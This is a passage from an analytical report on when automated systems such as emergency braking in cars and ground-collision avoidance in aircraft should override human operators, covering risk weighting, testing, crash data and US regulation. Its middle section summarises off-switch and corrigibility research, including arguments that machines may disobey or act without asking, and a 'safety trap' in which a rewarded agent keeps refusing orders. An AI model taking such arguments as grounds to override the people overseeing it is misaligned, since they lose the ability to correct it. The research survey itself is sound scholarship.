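An unneeded override can also endanger a bystander to protect someone else. In the earlier example of a parked car on a fast road, needless hard braking harms the braking car's driver by 1 unit and the driver behind by an expected 9. Suppose q is 0.08 and the collision with the parked car would harm only the braking car's driver. Braking then reduces her expected loss from a collision by 6.4 and adds 0.9 from needless stops, so she benefits. But it adds an expected loss of 8.3 for the driver behind, so it does more harm than good overall. A manufacturer that counted only harm to its own customers would still make the car brake.

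If the object may be a person, braking removes an expected loss of 64, while needless stops add an expected loss of only 9.2. This calculation gives equal weight to creating a danger and failing to remove one. Many people think creating a danger is worse, and the driver behind was safe until the car braked. Suppose the designer gives this view strong weight by counting harm to that driver three times over. Then c rises from 10 to 28, and the threshold for a person rises from 0.012 to 0.034. At a q of 0.08, the car should still brake.

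The driver behind has some responsibility for keeping a safe distance. Geisslinger and colleagues give less weight to the risk to road users who helped create it, and treat the following vehicle as responsible in a rear-end collision. Halving the weight of harm to the driver behind would reduce c to 5.5. But a child in the back seat of that car did not choose the distance, so the reduction cannot fairly apply to everyone in the car.

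Another defence is that a driver who follows a braking car is at other times a pedestrian, so a rule that reduces total harm will probably reduce his own risk over a lifetime. This is less convincing for someone whose risks are unusual. A motorcyclist, for instance, would suffer far more than a car driver from running into the back of a braking car.

### Proposals for distributing risk

These conflicts arise even when no human is driving, and most published proposals come from work on self-driving cars. Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles into one cost, and their planner chooses the path with the lowest total of this cost, discomfort and delay:

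cost of risk = w₁ × (average risk − reduction for responsibility) + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × (greatest harm)^γ

Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. The last term comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to whoever is worst off, and γ, which is at least 1, reduces this term's influence. The table applies each principle separately to an invented choice between carrying on and braking hard.

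| | Carry on | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Own driver's risk | 0 | 0.02 |
| Following driver's risk | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average risk | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Inequality | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A planner that minimised only the average risk would carry on, because braking creates slightly more risk than it removes. The other two principles favour braking, since carrying on puts all the risk on the pedestrian, who would also suffer the worst injury.

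With equal weights, the decision depends almost entirely on the greatest possible harm. Even with γ at 10, this harm adds 0.35 to the cost of carrying on, about six times as much as average risk and inequality together. It would add just as much if the chance of hitting the pedestrian were one in a million. Priority for the worst-off therefore brings back the problem of the tanker unless the designer gives the greatest possible harm a small weight.

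Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" planner that considered only the risk to its own car. The car's own risk was similar with both, but the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was much lower with their planner. The simulated crashes gave less clear support for this result, because the total harm to road users outside the car was about the same with both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The tests left out the responsibility principle because the other road users did not react to the car. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to social consensus.

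Later work has used similar principles. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a driving program to reduce average risk, inequality and rare catastrophic outcomes while treating all road users equally. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimise risk from each road user's perspective in turn, not only the automated car's. A designer of overrides could use any of these methods to divide L and c among the people affected. None of them accounts for the drawbacks of taking control from a human driver, because they are designed for cars without one.

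### The off-switch game

A human driver may be a victim of the collision, but she may also know something the machine does not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study when a machine should defer to such a person. In the model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose it and wait while a human either allows it or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value of U. The robot's goal is to get the human as much value as possible.

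The advantage of waiting over the robot's best other option is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. If the human is rational, she allows the action whenever U is positive and stops it whenever U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever U could be either positive or negative. This remains true if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, because the human will stop it in the other 1 per cent of cases.

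The model also fits an override if the action is braking and the driver's decision whether to brake replaces her approval. In the running example, a single camera report gives a 9 per cent probability that the threat is real. Braking for a real threat gains eL, and braking for a false one loses 1. The table assumes that the driver never brakes for a false threat and that her braking works as well as the car's.

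| Object | Car brakes at once | Car defers to a perfect driver | Car defers to a driver who stops for 12% of real threats | Share she must stop for to make deferring better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light debris | −0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 | Any |
| Parked car | 6.3 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 87% |
| Person | 71 | 72 | 8.6 | 99% |

Deferring to a perfect driver is always best, because she avoids the needless stops. But the advantage is less than 1 unit in every row, while the loss from deferring to a poor driver grows with severity. So the more severe the collision, the more reliable a driver has to be before the car should defer to her. The threshold formula gives almost the same limits, 86 per cent for the parked car and 99 per cent for the person.

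Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider humans who make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. In their model, a human makes more mistakes when little is at stake, and a number β measures how random her choices are. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact rule for the case in which the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives only if

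|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

Suppose μ is 5 and σ is 10. The robot should wait for the human if β is 10 or less, and act without her if β is higher, which means her choices are more random. At a β of 10, she would allow an action worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time. Greater uncertainty about U makes waiting more attractive, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the machine artificially unsure so that it defers more reduces the value it can provide.

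### When disobeying makes things worse

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a robot a series of orders. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot does not know what she wants. It can either follow each order or infer her preferences from all her orders so far and take the action that best satisfies them. Milli and colleagues call the extra value from inferring her preferences, compared with following each order, the autonomy advantage.

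It can be proved that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it should always obey only if the human is perfectly rational. When the human is less rational, the advantage takes longer to appear, because the robot learns less from their orders about what they want, but it eventually becomes larger.

The proof depends on the robot's model being correct. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant extras still did better than a blindly obedient one, and it obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model.

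A car that corrects some mistakes can still do worse than one that always obeys, if it also blocks right decisions. Suppose a driver makes the right decision 80 per cent of the time, and each wrong action causes a loss of 10. A car that always obeys her loses 2 per decision on average. A car that corrects half of her mistakes and never blocks a right decision loses 1. But suppose its designers did not allow for drivers who leave the lane to let an ambulance through, and for this and similar reasons it also blocks 15 per cent of her right decisions. It then loses 1 from the mistakes it does not correct and 1.2 from the decisions it wrongly blocks, a total of 2.2, which is worse than always obeying her.

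Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect a faulty model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether its model would have led it to choose the same action based on that order alone. If the actions often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience while their models remain unreliable.

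In both models, deference is valuable because a person's choice carries information about which action is best. Ignoring that choice is worse when the machine has a wrong model of what the person wants, because it will then treat good decisions as mistakes. Both models assume that the machine and the human have the same goal. They therefore apply most directly when only the operator is at risk, and they give no reason to defer to a driver who knowingly endangers a pedestrian.

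### When the driver has had no time to choose

A driver who looks up from her phone half a second before the last safe moment to brake has not yet chosen anything. Her foot is off the brake whether the object ahead is a car or a shadow, so the position of her foot is no evidence of which it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cover this case. If the human's response does not depend on the value of the action, a machine that waits for it is choosing at random between acting and not acting, which cannot be better than the better of the two.

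Asking the driver would also use up the time available to stop. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the case for deference assumes a rational human, a single round of interaction and feedback with no downside. When asking for feedback has a downside, such as delay, the best machine will sometimes act without asking. In the running example, the median driver would respond too late to stop.

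At that moment, deferring to the driver does nothing for her. This conclusion does not apply to a driver with five seconds left. It also does not excuse a designer whose system could have warned her three seconds earlier, because the designer would then have taken away the time she needed to choose. Her earlier choices can matter too. If she has set the car to brake as late as possible, the setting is evidence of how much she dislikes needless braking, but it provides no information about this obstacle. Once she begins to steer, her actions provide information again.

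When the car overrides the driver, it acts on someone else's choice in place of the one she has not made. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) observes that such a machine disobeys its user but not its developers. The car is carrying out a decision its designers made months or years earlier, without having seen the road she is on.

### Replies and extensions

Neth argues that the machine in the off-switch game will not always defer to the human, even when she has time to respond, because her signal may be misleading. In his example, a digital assistant can book a hotel for Alice or ask her first. The booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, but 40.5 − 41ε if she answers wrongly with probability ε. The assistant should therefore book without asking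 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. A driver who panics and presses the accelerator instead of the brake also sends a misleading signal, and drivers probably panic in more than 1.2 per cent of emergencies.

Neth also separates deferring to a signal from learning from it. An assistant that can hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself never does worse on average than one that doesn't listen, even if she is sometimes wrong. A car can likewise treat pressure on the accelerator as evidence without letting it cancel the braking. But such a car may ignore a correct signal if its initial probabilities are wrong. Neth concludes that the off-switch game doesn't keep people safe from a machine with faulty estimates, as it was supposed to.

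The original game also gives the human all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something the other does not. In their example, a program has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the program knows which version the code suits. On the wrong system, the older code does little harm, but the newer code crashes the computer. The average payoff is 1 if the program always asks first, and 1.75 if it runs the older code at once and asks only about the newer code. The best policy is to ask when a mistake would be serious and the user has information that could prevent it.

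Garber and colleagues prove that the machine never needs to defer if the human knows nothing useful that the machine lacks. This applies to a driver who has not looked up, but a driver who can see that the obstacle is a shadow may know something the machine does not. They also found that giving the human more information can make the best machine defer less, so a better display would help the driver but might not reduce overrides.

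Agrawal and colleagues show that deference can also break down when several machines interact, even if each would defer when acting alone. Individual deference carries over to the group if the value of the machines' joint action is the sum of the separate values, but it can fail otherwise. The value is not additive when two cars approach each other, since a swerve that saves both drivers if one car makes it could kill them if both do.

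*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) starts from a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic. The handler can recognise actions that reach her goal but cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones, while the dog can tell them all apart. The dog's best policy is to obey unless the order is harmful. If no safe route to the goal exists, the pair can end up in a "safety trap", in which the dog keeps preventing harm and the handler never reaches her goal. The dog prefers this because it earns a reward for each harmful order it refuses. A designer who rewarded a car for every override could create the same incentive.

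The dog in this model is never uncertain, so it needs no threshold, but its rewards imply one. It gains 1 for refusing a harmful order and loses 1 for obeying one, so refusing is better by 2. When an order is harmless, refusing is worse by 1. An unsure dog should therefore refuse when the probability of harm exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one third. That threshold would suit a stumble on the kerb but would be too high for a step in front of a bus, and these rewards give the same threshold for both.

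Other researchers do not want deference to depend on estimates of value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a system should accept human correction even if its code contains errors, which is when its estimates are least reliable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five separate goals in strict order, with deference to humans above usefulness, much as Auto GCAS ranks avoiding harm above avoiding the ground. It proves an upper limit on the probability of breaking the safety goals, even when the machine has learned them imperfectly. To use such a ranking in a car, a designer would have to decide whether a driver who does nothing has given an instruction. If doing nothing counts as an instruction, the car may never brake for a driver who is looking at her phone. Otherwise, the ranking does not limit the override, and the designer still needs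 a threshold.

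## Testing the threshold before and after release

A threshold calculated correctly from the formula can still work badly if the car's probability estimates are wrong. Engineers therefore test the whole system, starting where a mistake can't hurt anyone. They simulate encounters, replay recordings of ordinary operation and drive at dummy targets on a track. Then they run the system in real traffic without letting it act, and record what it would have done. After release, they monitor crashes and complaints.

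### From simulation to silent running

A simulation can send a car towards a pedestrian thousands of times, with different speeds, road surfaces and reaction times. No other test produces so many collisions, so simulations supply most of the evidence on missed overrides. Their results can be misleading if the simulated sensors or people behave unrealistically. Engineers also need to set some encounters aside for the final test, because a threshold tuned on one set will look better on that set than on new encounters.

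Replay is better for counting unneeded overrides. Engineers run the software on recordings of real journeys in which nobody crashed, so each time it would have intervened, the operator avoided a crash without it. They can see that the car would have braked for a shadow, but they cannot tell whether the driver behind would have stopped in time, because the car did not brake in the recording.

Track tests use real sensors, tyres and brakes, and can expose delays that a simulation leaves out. But each run takes time, so testers do few, usually in good conditions and with targets the designers know in advance.

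Silent running can test the collision probability, q, because q describes what happens if the driver keeps control, and during silent running she always does. Suppose a fleet records 500 situations in which the computer estimated q at about 0.08. If the estimate is right, about 40 should end in a collision. If only 4 do, the true probability is about 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.012 for a parked car, so the computer would brake when it should not.

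A silent system lets collisions happen that it might have prevented. A manufacturer can instead keep an older version active while testing a new one silently, but the older version will then prevent some of the collisions that would have confirmed the new one's decisions to brake. Silent testing also can't measure how drivers react when the car actually brakes.

### The curve traced by a moving threshold

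A single test result describes the system at one threshold. To compare thresholds, engineers plot the collisions prevented against the unneeded overrides at each setting, on a graph usually called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The table gives invented points on such a curve for a million hours of driving that include 100 avoidable collisions.

| Threshold | Collisions prevented | Unneeded overrides | Extra unneeded overrides per extra collision prevented |
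|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 20 | – |
| 0.2 | 75 | 55 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 105 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 405 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 96 | 2,005 | 400 |

The curve rises steeply and then flattens. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 prevents 15 more collisions and adds 35 unneeded overrides, while the last step prevents only 4 more collisions and adds 1,600 unneeded overrides, or 400 per collision prevented. In the worked example, the benefit of one correct override equaled the harm of 80 unneeded ones when the obstacle was a parked car, and of 800 when it was a person. If all these collisions were with parked cars, the designer should stop lowering the threshold at about 0.01. If they were all with people, the last step would also be worthwhile.

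The same table can be used to check the computer's calibration. If its probability estimates are accurate, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 should add between 9 and 99 unneeded overrides for each additional collision prevented, and here it adds 33. If a test found 1,000, the estimates would be too high.

Changing the threshold moves the system along a curve that plots collisions prevented against unneeded overrides. A better sensor raises the whole curve, so the car can prevent more collisions with the same number of unneeded overrides. A manufacturer that reports only the collisions its system prevents leaves out the unneeded overrides, and any system could prevent as many collisions by braking often enough.

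### How many hours it takes to rule out a rare error

Suppose a car drives for n hours without an unneeded override. If such overrides really happen at a rate of r per hour, independently of one another, the probability of seeing none is

P(none in n hours) = e^(−rn)

If unneeded overrides occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is 3.0. Any rate above 3 ÷ n would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one, so the 3 ÷ n bound used earlier for calibration also applies to an hourly rate. After 1,000 hours without an unneeded override, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.003 per hour, or one in 333 hours. A single unneeded override in that time raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n.

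*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes limits for small aircraft that show how heavy this burden is. It separates nuisance activations, in which the system works as designed but acts unnecessarily, from erroneous ones, which are caused by a fault such as a mistake in the terrain database. The last column applies the 3 ÷ n rule to the proposed limits.

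| Error | Proposed limit per flight hour | Error-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance during continuous low flight over mountains | 0.1 | 30 |
| Nuisance in cruise at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, near airports | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| The same, en route | 0.00001 | 300,000 |

LeClair and colleagues drew on 61.3 hours of test flights with an experimental system, which they describe as showing low nuisance. Even if those hours had contained no unneeded activations, the upper bound on the rate of such activations would be about 0.05 per hour. That would meet the first limit in the table if all the hours were the kind of flying that limit covers, but it is fifty times the second limit.

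They conclude that flight tests alone cannot establish such failure rates and that developers need large numbers of randomised simulations. Simulated hours are easy to accumulate, but they can bound the rates of only those errors that the simulation can produce. If the simulated ground and the system's terrain data come from the same faulty map, the simulation will never show the system hitting a mountain that the map omits. The simulated flights must also resemble real use, and the count of hours should restart after any software update that changes when the system acts.

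A limit on missed overrides per flight hour can be far too easy to meet. LeClair and colleagues suggest that the system should fail to clear terrain at most once in 1,000 flight hours. They quote an FAA estimate that small single-engine aircraft have about one fatal accident in restricted visibility from operational and airframe-related causes per 10,000 hours. If dangerous dives were no more common than that, a system that never prevented a crash would meet the limit. Their other proposal is more demanding because it requires the system to succeed more often than an average pilot would from the same point.

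They also recommend the risk ratio, a measure from airborne collision avoidance that divides the risk of collision with the system by the risk without it. Suppose 100 aircraft would crash without a system. With it, 5 crash in conditions it does not cover, 2 crash despite a recovery and 1 crashes because of a false recovery. The ratio is 8 ÷ 100, or 0.08. It reflects both the crashes the system prevents and those it causes, but not unneeded overrides that end safely.

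### A ground collision system for small aircraft

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), a University of Tulsa evaluation for the FAA, measured both errors in one system. (The report is dated March 2025 on its cover but March 2024 on its documentation page.) The system was NASA software adapted for a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft. Like the fighter version, it acts only when its escape routes have nearly run out, but those routes include climbing turns to either side as well as a straight climb.

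To measure how well the system prevented crashes, Hook and colleagues simulated 64,493 flights over 2,500 square miles of southern California, with random speeds, bank angles and winds. One autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground, and another flew the recovery when the system triggered it. They checked for crashes against a separate, more detailed terrain map, so an error in the system's own map could show up as a crash.

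The system activated in 49,804 of these flights, and 771 of those ended in a crash. The headline figure of 98.5 per cent is the share of activations that the aircraft survived. The system did not activate in the other flights, and none of them crashed except one, which Hook and colleagues discarded because the aircraft had started too close to the ground.

The failures were concentrated in mountains and at low speeds, where a small aircraft has little power to climb. Left-turning recoveries succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time and right-turning ones 98.8 per cent, probably because the software predicted left turns less accurately. The overall success rate of 98.5 per cent therefore depends on the mix of flights the researchers chose to simulate, and a pilot who flies mainly among mountains would probably get less protection.

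To measure nuisance activations, the researchers replayed real flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021. The aircraft broadcast their position and speed about once a second, and the researchers calculated missing values, such as bank angle, from those signals. They ran the software on 8,241 flight segments, totalling 3,377 hours. It would have taken control at least once in 34 per cent of the segments, although none of the flights ended in a collision. In total, it would have activated 6,757 times, or twice per flight hour.

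Most of these activations occurred near runways. The software ignores the ground inside a rectangle around each known runway, since aircraft must fly low to land, but many aircraft triggered it just before entering the rectangle. Student pilots were the most affected, because they practise touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again, often several times in one flight. By the study's counts, the 4 per cent of segments with five or more activations accounted for about 43 per cent of all activations.

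Some activations came from errors in the recorded positions, which sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway when it was on it. These errors were brief, but they matter because an automatic pull-up just before landing could itself be dangerous. Hook and colleagues considered other activations warranted, such as those during practice emergency landings away from an airport. The pilots climbed away without help, but activation was still reasonable because the system had no way to detect that they were practising.

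In the March recordings, the software activated 1,819 times with the runway rectangles and 3,482 times without them. Larger zones would prevent more activations, and Hook and colleagues suggest ignoring the ground within a set distance of a runway. But these zones also remove protection from a pilot who is about to crash short of the runway. Hook and colleagues counted nuisance activations with and without the rectangles, but did not measure how many crashes would get through in either case or with a larger zone.

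The simulations also suggest that the system could often have waited longer before acting, which would reduce nuisance. The software acts when its predicted escape path comes within 50 feet of the ground, but most simulated recoveries stayed higher than that. One reason is that its compressed terrain map usually places the ground too high, typically by about 15 feet, because its designers allowed errors only in the cautious direction. Waiting would help most over open country, since near a runway the pilot intends to reach the ground anyway.

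The result does not contradict the flight tests that LeClair and colleagues describe, because those tests used a different version of the software and different hardware. A rate of two per hour would have produced about 120 activations in their 61.3 hours. A short flight test can detect a nuisance rate that high, but it cannot establish a rate of one in 1,000 hours.

### AEB in crash statistics

Cars on the road have supplied far more evidence than any test programme could. In January 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which US carmakers and NHTSA share data, published a study that matched the equipment of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports. Automatic emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023. It reduced crashes with pedestrians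 and other people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent.

Researchers usually don't know how far each car has driven, so large studies of AEB compare the crashes it should prevent with crashes it should not affect. The second group is often crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. Needless braking can cause these crashes, so using them for comparison can hide the harm from unneeded overrides. Suppose cars without AEB run into 100 vehicles and are struck from behind 100 times. Cars with AEB run into only 50, a 50 per cent reduction. If needless braking also raises the number of times they are struck from behind to 110, the ratio between the two groups is 50 ÷ 110 instead of 50 ÷ 100, and the apparent reduction grows to about 55 per cent.

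An earlier study, published by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS in 2017, avoided this problem. It compared crash rates per insured vehicle in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. Cars with a warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead half as often as the same models without them, but were struck from behind 20 per cent more often. If both kinds of crash are equally common without the two systems, cars that have them are in 15 per cent fewer rear-end crashes overall.

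The 20 per cent increase reflects correct overrides as well as unneeded ones. A car that stops hard for a real obstacle can also be struck from behind, and some of the cars struck this way would otherwise have hit the car ahead. The systems were also early ones. Still, the finding supports including harm to the driver behind in c, the loss from an unneeded override, and suggests that correct overrides cause some of this harm too.

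The evidence on pedestrians is less consistent. Monfort and Mueller cite a 27 per cent reduction, three times the figure from the 2025 study. The gap may reflect differences in the vehicles and crashes included. The study that reported the 27 per cent reduction found no benefit in the dark without street lighting or on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, conditions in which a collision is especially likely to kill. Lowering the threshold for severe collisions does little good in these conditions if the car detects the pedestrian too late for braking to help.

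### Telling a low threshold from a fault

Complaints and recalls provide evidence of unneeded overrides that crash statistics miss. In 2026, Hyundai recalled about 421,000 vehicles over problems with automatic emergency braking. Land Line reports that Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, has also issued a recall over automatic emergency brakes, and that an investigation of Freightliner trucks remains open. The Hyundai figure counts every vehicle that may share the problem, not false activations, and it doesn't give the hourly rate of false activations needed to estimate total harm.

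NHTSA's investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas, which it closed in July 2026, is weaker evidence about AEB because it concerned driver-assistance modes that the driver switches on. When a car brakes in those modes, it is using control that the driver chose to give it.

An unneeded override may mean that the threshold is too low, or that a sensor or the software has misread the road. The car's records can help show which. Suppose a car brakes for a shadow after estimating q at 0.02, with a threshold of 0.012. The car has worked as designed, because 98 per cent of its overrides at that probability should be unneeded. If drivers find this intolerable, the designer should raise the threshold. But if the car estimated q at 0.95, no reasonable threshold would have prevented the override, and the error lies in the estimate.

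A single incident cannot show whether the machine's probability estimates are accurate, because even with accurate estimates, one in 20 overrides made at 0.95 will be unnecessary. Engineers have to collect many overrides with similar estimates and count how many were needed. If shadows triggered half of those made at 0.95, the estimates are badly calibrated and the manufacturer should correct the sensor or software. Raising the threshold instead would reduce complaints, but the machine would also fail to make more of the overrides that were needed, and few people would notice.

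A system can also issue many unneeded alerts when it has no fault and its estimates are not wildly wrong. Olszta and Olson, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, analysed 36,689 pieces of advice that TCAS had given pilots around five busy airports, looking for alerts that arise because the system's criteria conflict with the vertical separation that air traffic controllers normally and safely use. Two aircraft can be exactly where the controller wants them and still be close enough to trigger an alert. Analysing a large collection of routine alerts can reveal this conflict, which checking each aircraft for defects would never do.

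Testing is harder for trucks because their weight changes with every trip. Lewie Pugh, of a US association of independent truckers, told a House committee in 2024 that stopping a tanker full of moving liquid is completely different from stopping a trailer of paper towels. The load affects both how much braking can reduce a collision's harm and how dangerous needless braking is. A threshold that passed every test with one load may be wrong for another.

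### The US standard for automatic braking

The main US test of AEB is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024. It requires new cars and other light vehicles to brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle ahead at any speed above 10 and below 145 km/h. For a pedestrian, the upper limit is 73 km/h, which barely covers the car in the running example, at 72 km/h. At 80 km/h, the standard requires a car to brake for another car but not for a person, although the person is far more likely to die. The limit is presumably lower for pedestrians because they are hard to detect from far enough away.

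In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the target. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA (2024) refused, estimating that this would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and 1 more death a year among pedestrians alone. It also refused the carmakers' request to let a car pass a test by succeeding in, for example, five of seven runs.

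The second refusal makes the test much stricter. A car that avoids contact in 95 per cent of runs has a more than 99 per cent chance of doing so in at least five out of seven, but only a 70 per cent chance of doing so in all seven. To have a 95 per cent chance of seven clean runs, it must avoid contact in about 99.3 per cent of runs. Manufacturers therefore have to build in a margin, for example by making the car brake earlier.

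The standard tests for unneeded overrides much less thoroughly. It has two false-activation tests, one in which the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks and one in which it passes between two parked cars. The car fails if it adds braking of 0.25 g or more, about a third of full braking in the running example. NHTSA chose these situations because it considers them the most common and because existing systems have had trouble with them. A car that braked for an overpass shadow once in 1,000 hours could easily pass both tests.

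Carmakers objected that the no-contact rule would cause false braking. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, submitted a simulation in which a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstruction. At ten sensor readings a second, the car would get about three readings in that time. Higher speeds also require earlier decisions. To stop in time, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² must start braking 1.25 seconds before impact at 72 km/h and 1.74 seconds before at 100 km/h.

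NHTSA called the objection speculative because nobody had supplied data showing that false braking would increase. It had no data on the effect either, so its analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars. It added that the expected benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs. That ratio is a strong argument for having the rule, because false braking would have to cancel about 94 per cent of the benefits before the costs exceeded what was left. But it does not show that the rate will stay the same, or that this balance between the two errors is the best one.

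NHTSA intends to deal with false braking mainly through its power to order recalls of defective vehicles, because the situations that cause it vary too much for a fixed set of tests. The Alliance replied that it would be unfair to treat false braking as a defect if it results from making a system sensitive enough to pass. NHTSA answered that the standard does not require any car to brake unnecessarily. That is true of the text, but with a given sensor, a manufacturer can prevent more collisions only by accepting more unneeded overrides. NHTSA's answer works only if manufacturers can improve their sensors and software enough to pass without adding false braking.

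### The proposed delay

Whether they can do so in time is now in dispute. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency adopts a final rule, even though the title of its press release uses the word "extends".

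In 2024, NHTSA argued that the standard was practicable because one model, not designed to meet it, already avoided contact in almost every test. It also cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h against a stationary car, in which the share of vehicles that avoided the car in every run rose from 10 to 56 per cent in one model year. The agency now points to difficulties at high speed and in low light. Both can be true, because a standard that the best car nearly meets at moderate speeds can still be too hard for most cars to meet at 100 km/h or at night. NHTSA's stated concern, which Land Line quotes, is that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles.

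CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary. NHTSA has used tests and injury curves to predict that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. The number of deaths that a two-year delay would cause is uncertain, because some manufacturers may improve their systems before the deadline anyway.

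The Alliance wants changes to the standard as well as more time. It sued in January 2025, and the court suspended the case the next month while the government reviewed the rule, as National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* recounts. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, welcomed the proposal but said that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Carmakers could support that claim by running a compliant system silently in cars already on the road and publishing how often it would have braked unnecessarily. To test a target of one unneeded override in 100,000 hours, they would need at least 300,000 hours of driving, which 1,000 cars driven an hour a day would complete in 300 days.

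## Deciding who sets the threshold and who answers for it

FMVSS No. 127 specifies collisions that a car must avoid on a test track, but not how probable a collision must be before the car should brake on the road. Each manufacturer chooses that threshold, and the people at risk seldom learn what it is. Much of the choice is engineering, which manufacturers do better than anyone else. But it also requires judging how much risk to one person is acceptable to protect another, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

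### Dividing up the decision

In the threshold formula, c ÷ (c + eL), comparing L with c is mainly a value judgement, because it means deciding how many needless stops are as bad as one collision. The share of the loss that braking removes, e, is an engineering estimate, as are p, h and the likely injuries. Somebody also has to write the software, approve it and decide on later changes, including those delivered as updates.

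Different people can own these parts, but one owner can cancel another's decision. Suppose a regulator sets the values that give a threshold of 0.012 for a parked car. In the running example, q is 0.08 after a single camera report, so the car should brake. A manufacturer that wants fewer complaints can leave those values alone and assume that 87 per cent of drivers would stop in time, instead of 12 per cent. Then q falls to 0.0117, just under the threshold, and the car does nothing. A regulator that sets the values therefore also needs the power to check the manufacturer's calibration.

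An update can also change when the car brakes even if the threshold stays the same. For example, new software that made false camera reports ten times rarer would raise p after a report from 0.09 to 0.50. That update would be an improvement, but a bad one could move p just as far in the wrong direction. Approval should therefore cover the measured rates of both errors and lapse when an update changes them.

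### Who is fit to own each part

| Candidate | Knows most about | Controls | Main incentive | Answers to people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its sensors, brakes and software | Design and updates | Avoid complaints, recalls and lawsuits | In court, after the harm |
| Regulator | Crashes across all makes | Rules, approvals and recalls | Avoid public failures and disputes with industry | Through elected government and public comment |
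| Standards body | Methods of testing and calculation | Technical standards | Reach agreement among its members | Hardly at all |
| Fleet owner | Its routes, loads and operators | Purchasing, training and supervision | Keep vehicles working and insurance cheap | As an employer and in court |
| Operator | Her own habits and surroundings | Her driving and any settings | Arrive safely without annoyance | In court |

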